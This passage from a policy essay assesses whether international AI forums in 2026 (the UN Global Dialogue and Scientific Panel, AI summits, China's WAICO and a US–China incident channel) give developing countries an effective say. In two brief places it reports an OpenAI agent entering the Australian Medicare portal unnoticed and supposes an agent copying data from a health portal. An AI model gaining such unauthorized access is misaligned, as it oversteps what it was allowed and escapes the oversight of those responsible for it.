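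Speed matters most for urgent and fairly simple texts, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents, on which SC 42 has started a project. A Publicly Available Specification would suit this well. A simple majority can approve one, and it expires after at most six years unless the committee turns it into another type of document. But companies may build their systems around the provisional text, making it hard to change. SC 42 could reduce this risk by limiting the first version to two years and using that time to bring in experts from countries that had no part in writing it.

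## Do the new international AI forums give every state an effective say?

Almost any government can send a delegation to a two-day meeting, even though few poor countries can spare an expert for a standards committee. On 6 and 7 July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organizers promised on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website that every country would have "a seat at the table". A fair process requires more than attendance, because states have an effective say only if the participants can decide something.

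### What the UN Dialogue can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Its mandate is to let governments and others discuss international cooperation on AI and share what has worked. It cannot pass rules, raise money, punish anyone or decide who gets chips. Attending therefore does not commit a government to anything, which may be why no country forced a vote on the resolution.

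The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent six months preparing. They held regional, thematic and online consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. They also invited governments and outside groups to help chair the discussions.

The main written result is a summary by the two co-chairs. Such a summary records what the chairs heard and doesn't bind the states that were present. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

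1. AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring people together.

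Almost any government could accept all four areas, because they don't specify who has to do what, or by when. A week before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warned in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the Dialogue could become merely symbolic. They wanted it to end with a short list of workstreams, named leaders from different regions, a reporting cycle and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence. The four areas include none of these. First meetings seldom settle much, so the second session, in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the Dialogue.

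The broad wording also hides disagreement. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the bloc of 134 developing countries known as the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The three lawyers think access to AI technology is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

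### Capacity first or safety first

The written submissions support the same conclusion. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had sent one submission, governments would have supplied only about an eighth of the total. Someone who counted submissions might therefore conclude that the world's priority was safety, although the governments that would have to sign any agreement mostly had a different priority. The governments' ranking also combines all countries, and because most UN members are developing countries, it probably reflects the priorities of Kenya or Laos better than those of the United States or Germany.

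Albin argues that different priorities can make a bargain easier. Suppose that a poor country could require companies to report AI incidents, which would leave it 1 unit worse off and a rich country 4 units better off. The rich country could train the poor country's regulators, which would leave the rich country 2 units worse off and the poor country 5 units better off. Neither would do its part for nothing. If both act, the rich country gains 2 units overall and the poor country gains 4.

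The two aims also overlap, because a regulator who can't test a model can't warn anyone about its risks. Bąk and his co-authors argue that when officials in Southeast Asia can't evaluate an advanced model, it becomes harder for everyone to detect those risks and respond to them.

This bargain has two weaknesses. Many of those who ranked safety first were not governments, and a university or campaign group can't promise that its country will pay for training in Laos. The poor country's promise may also be worth less than 4 units, because rich countries have good reason to pay for cooperation from a state that hosts large data centres but less reason if it has no data centres or AI developers.

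The amount of money under discussion is modest. In February, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. Shared equally among 134 countries, that is about $22 million each. The whole fund would equal about 1% of the $285.9 billion that Cai and Guan cite for private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. It could train many regulators but would buy little computing power. The Dialogue can discuss the fund but cannot create it or make payments depend on safety promises.

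### Forty independent experts

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, and an independent review helped select the members. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. Members serve for three years and represent neither governments nor companies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

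The panel released a preliminary report the week before the Dialogue. According to IT-Online, the report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Events had already borne out this warning when the delegates met in Geneva, because OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal and nobody had noticed.

Some commentators compare the AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose main summaries governments approve line by line. That procedure is slow, but a government can't easily disown a finding it has approved. The AI panel's experts finished their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That speed helps in such a fast-moving field, but governments may find the report easier to ignore than an IPCC summary.

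An independent assessment helps a country without its own AI specialists in negotiations, because the country no longer has to rely on what companies or richer governments tell it. But the panel reviews existing research, much of which comes from the countries that already lead in AI. Danish, who works at the South Centre, a research organization set up by developing countries, wants the panel to study questions that matter more to other countries. These include how much AI companies earn from developing countries' data and who can use the most advanced models.

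### Summits and a new organization in Shanghai

The host of an AI summit has much more control over the agenda than any one country has at the UN. The series began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Twenty-eight countries and the EU supported the declaration from Britain's summit. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to a South Centre policy brief by Narayanan and Danish.

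The agenda broadened as the list of signatories grew. "Secure and trusted AI" is only one of seven themes in the New Delhi declaration, alongside economic growth, access to AI resources and job skills. Developing countries clearly gained influence over the agenda, but they did so because India was the host, and another host could change the agenda again. The declaration is also voluntary, so the countries that already led in AI gave up little by letting others shape it.

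AI companies made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to help people understand how AI is used in practice and to strengthen tests in more languages and cultural settings. A Kenyan who wanted chatbots tested in Swahili might get this sooner from a company's promise than from an ISO working group, but she couldn't do much if the company broke that promise.

China has gone further and founded a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, a year after China had proposed it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia.

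President Xi Jinping said in a speech that WAICO answered the call of the Global South, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That is about 37 places for each of the 134 countries. He objected to stretching the concept of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. Indonesia may have found these objections more persuasive after the United States added it in November to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

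As an organization with staff and a budget, WAICO can run programmes between meetings, which the Dialogue cannot. But it may not give all its members an effective say, because China proposed it, hosts it and has a far larger AI industry than any of the other founders named above. Unless the voting rules, budget and appointments limit China's influence, Laos may have no more control over WAICO's decisions than Malaysia has over American chip rules. WAICO's 29 founders also make up only about 15% of the UN's membership.

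### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. They agreed to continue their AI talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had already held a first round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except in the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

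In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff their alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

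Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

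Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents should lead to an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal and copied some statistics, the incident would have required a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

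Neither trigger would have helped Australia, because the portal wasn't in either country. Triolo also argues that both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Until they do, officials could have a working line to Beijing but no information about incidents to share.

### Applying the five questions again

The fairness test used on the compute rules gives nearly opposite results for these two forums.

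| Question | UN Dialogue | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | The General Assembly, then the co-chairs after open consultations | The two governments |
| Who was present? | 163 countries, with companies, researchers and civil society | The two governments |
| Who could change the text? | Anyone could suggest changes, but the co-chairs wrote the summary | The two governments |
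| Who could refuse? | Everyone, though there was nothing binding to refuse | Either of the two, but no other state |
| Who gained? | Nobody very much so far | Both if it works, and other states only indirectly |

Developing countries' main concern did get into the co-chairs' summary of the UN dialogue in Geneva, which is some evidence of their influence there. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argued that access to AI without the ability to use it is not inclusion. The summary makes nearly the same point in its first area of convergence. Many others in Geneva probably argued this too, so the South Centre can't claim all the credit.

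The four areas left out the more demanding requests. The South Centre wanted countries to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource and technology transfer to be mandatory, but the co-chairs called only for "access to relevant technologies and resources". Developing countries could thus influence the wording as long as it placed no burden on anyone.

For any third country, the US–China channel fails on all four questions about process. That matters less for alerts, because a warning that an AI system has interfered with nuclear command and control has to reach two leaders quickly and in secret, and including more countries would hinder that. But the two governments may also decide which tests a model should pass before release. Those tests would affect everyone who uses the model, and there is no comparable need for secrecy.

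### Can developing countries bargain together?

The South Centre's statement makes seven demands:

- control over national data and a share of the benefits from its use
- money for AI infrastructure, including the proposed Global Fund
- more partnerships to build capacity, including between developing countries
- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology
- support for open-source AI
- national rules that are compatible but need not be identical
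- a real part in setting standards and designing safety tests.

It also says that talks on AI governance "will be legitimate only if" the Global South has an equal voice in them, which matches Kaul's claim when that is read as a claim about legitimacy. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) goes further, declaring that the emerging AI order already "lacks legitimacy". Neither statement threatens that developing countries will refuse to cooperate, and few of them have anything to withhold that matters as much as Indonesia's viruses did. The most obvious thing they could withhold is data, but AI companies have already copied much of what is online.

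Developing countries would have more to withhold if they acted together. Cai and Guan, in their report for Fudan University, think it unlikely that they will soon form a single bloc. They sort these countries by what each can do and what each wants, which gives four types:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- Southeast Asian countries try to balance the rules of competing powers.
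- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape rules of their own.
- Small island states in the Pacific and Caribbean rely mostly on regional and international bodies.

Developing countries are divided over chip policy. The United Arab Emirates already has its own deal with Washington, so it has little to gain from joining Brazil in a campaign against US licences. They are also divided over human rights. Uruguay endorsed human rights law in its own statement in Geneva, but the statement it gave for the Group of 77 at the General Assembly in February left the subject out.

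Still, countries can bargain together on one issue while they disagree about others. In climate talks, the Group of 77 includes both oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas, yet it has repeatedly made joint demands for money. Cai and Guan themselves expect looser coalitions on particular subjects, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. Such coalitions seem more realistic than a bloc that agrees on everything. They would work better on subjects like language testing, where nearly all these countries want the same thing, than on chip exports, where each can hope for a private deal.

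### A seat without power, or power without a seat

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. There is a reasonable case for his position. In a body where every state had one vote, countries with no AI industry could approve limits whose burdens fell almost entirely on others. Large negotiations are also slow, as the WHO's members have found with the pandemic annex. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could make people elsewhere safer long before 193 governments reached one.

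However, this argument supports letting the two powers act first; it doesn't justify ignoring everyone else. They are likely to concentrate on the dangers they both fear, such as a cyberattack that each might blame on the other, and unlikely to discuss cancer-detection software that fails on patients in Ghana. Trump's plan for joint guardrails also shows that he accepts international limits on AI in principle, as long as he and Xi write them.

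China says it wants every country to take part, and its offer of training is useful, but it too negotiates alone with Washington about advanced models. Whatever its merits, Cai and Guan's view that developing countries need capability more than seats in the forums also suits China, which is offering to supply that capability.

Small states have already experienced being excluded from decisions that affect them. At the same November briefing, Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. If he follows through, Malaysia and Brazil could lose investment they have planned for, and the Geneva forum gave them no way to prevent it.

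Whether a state has an effective say depends on how much influence it has in a forum and how much the forum's decisions change. A small state has some influence over UN texts, which change very little, but none over decisions in the US–China talks, which could change a great deal. The US–China talks are more likely to benefit the small state this year, because a warning between Washington and Beijing might stop an attack that would have spread. But the small state can't count on that benefit, and it can do nothing if the two governments stop talking.

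The Dialogue could give every country a practical role without asking Washington or Beijing to give up any power. If each pair of UN members set up its own incident channel, they would need 18,528 channels, whereas a single UN register with one contact point per country would need 193 entries. Governments could agree in New York to create the register and a common form for alerts, and leave each state to decide what to report. The United States and China could keep their private line for the most sensitive cases and use the register to warn any other affected country.
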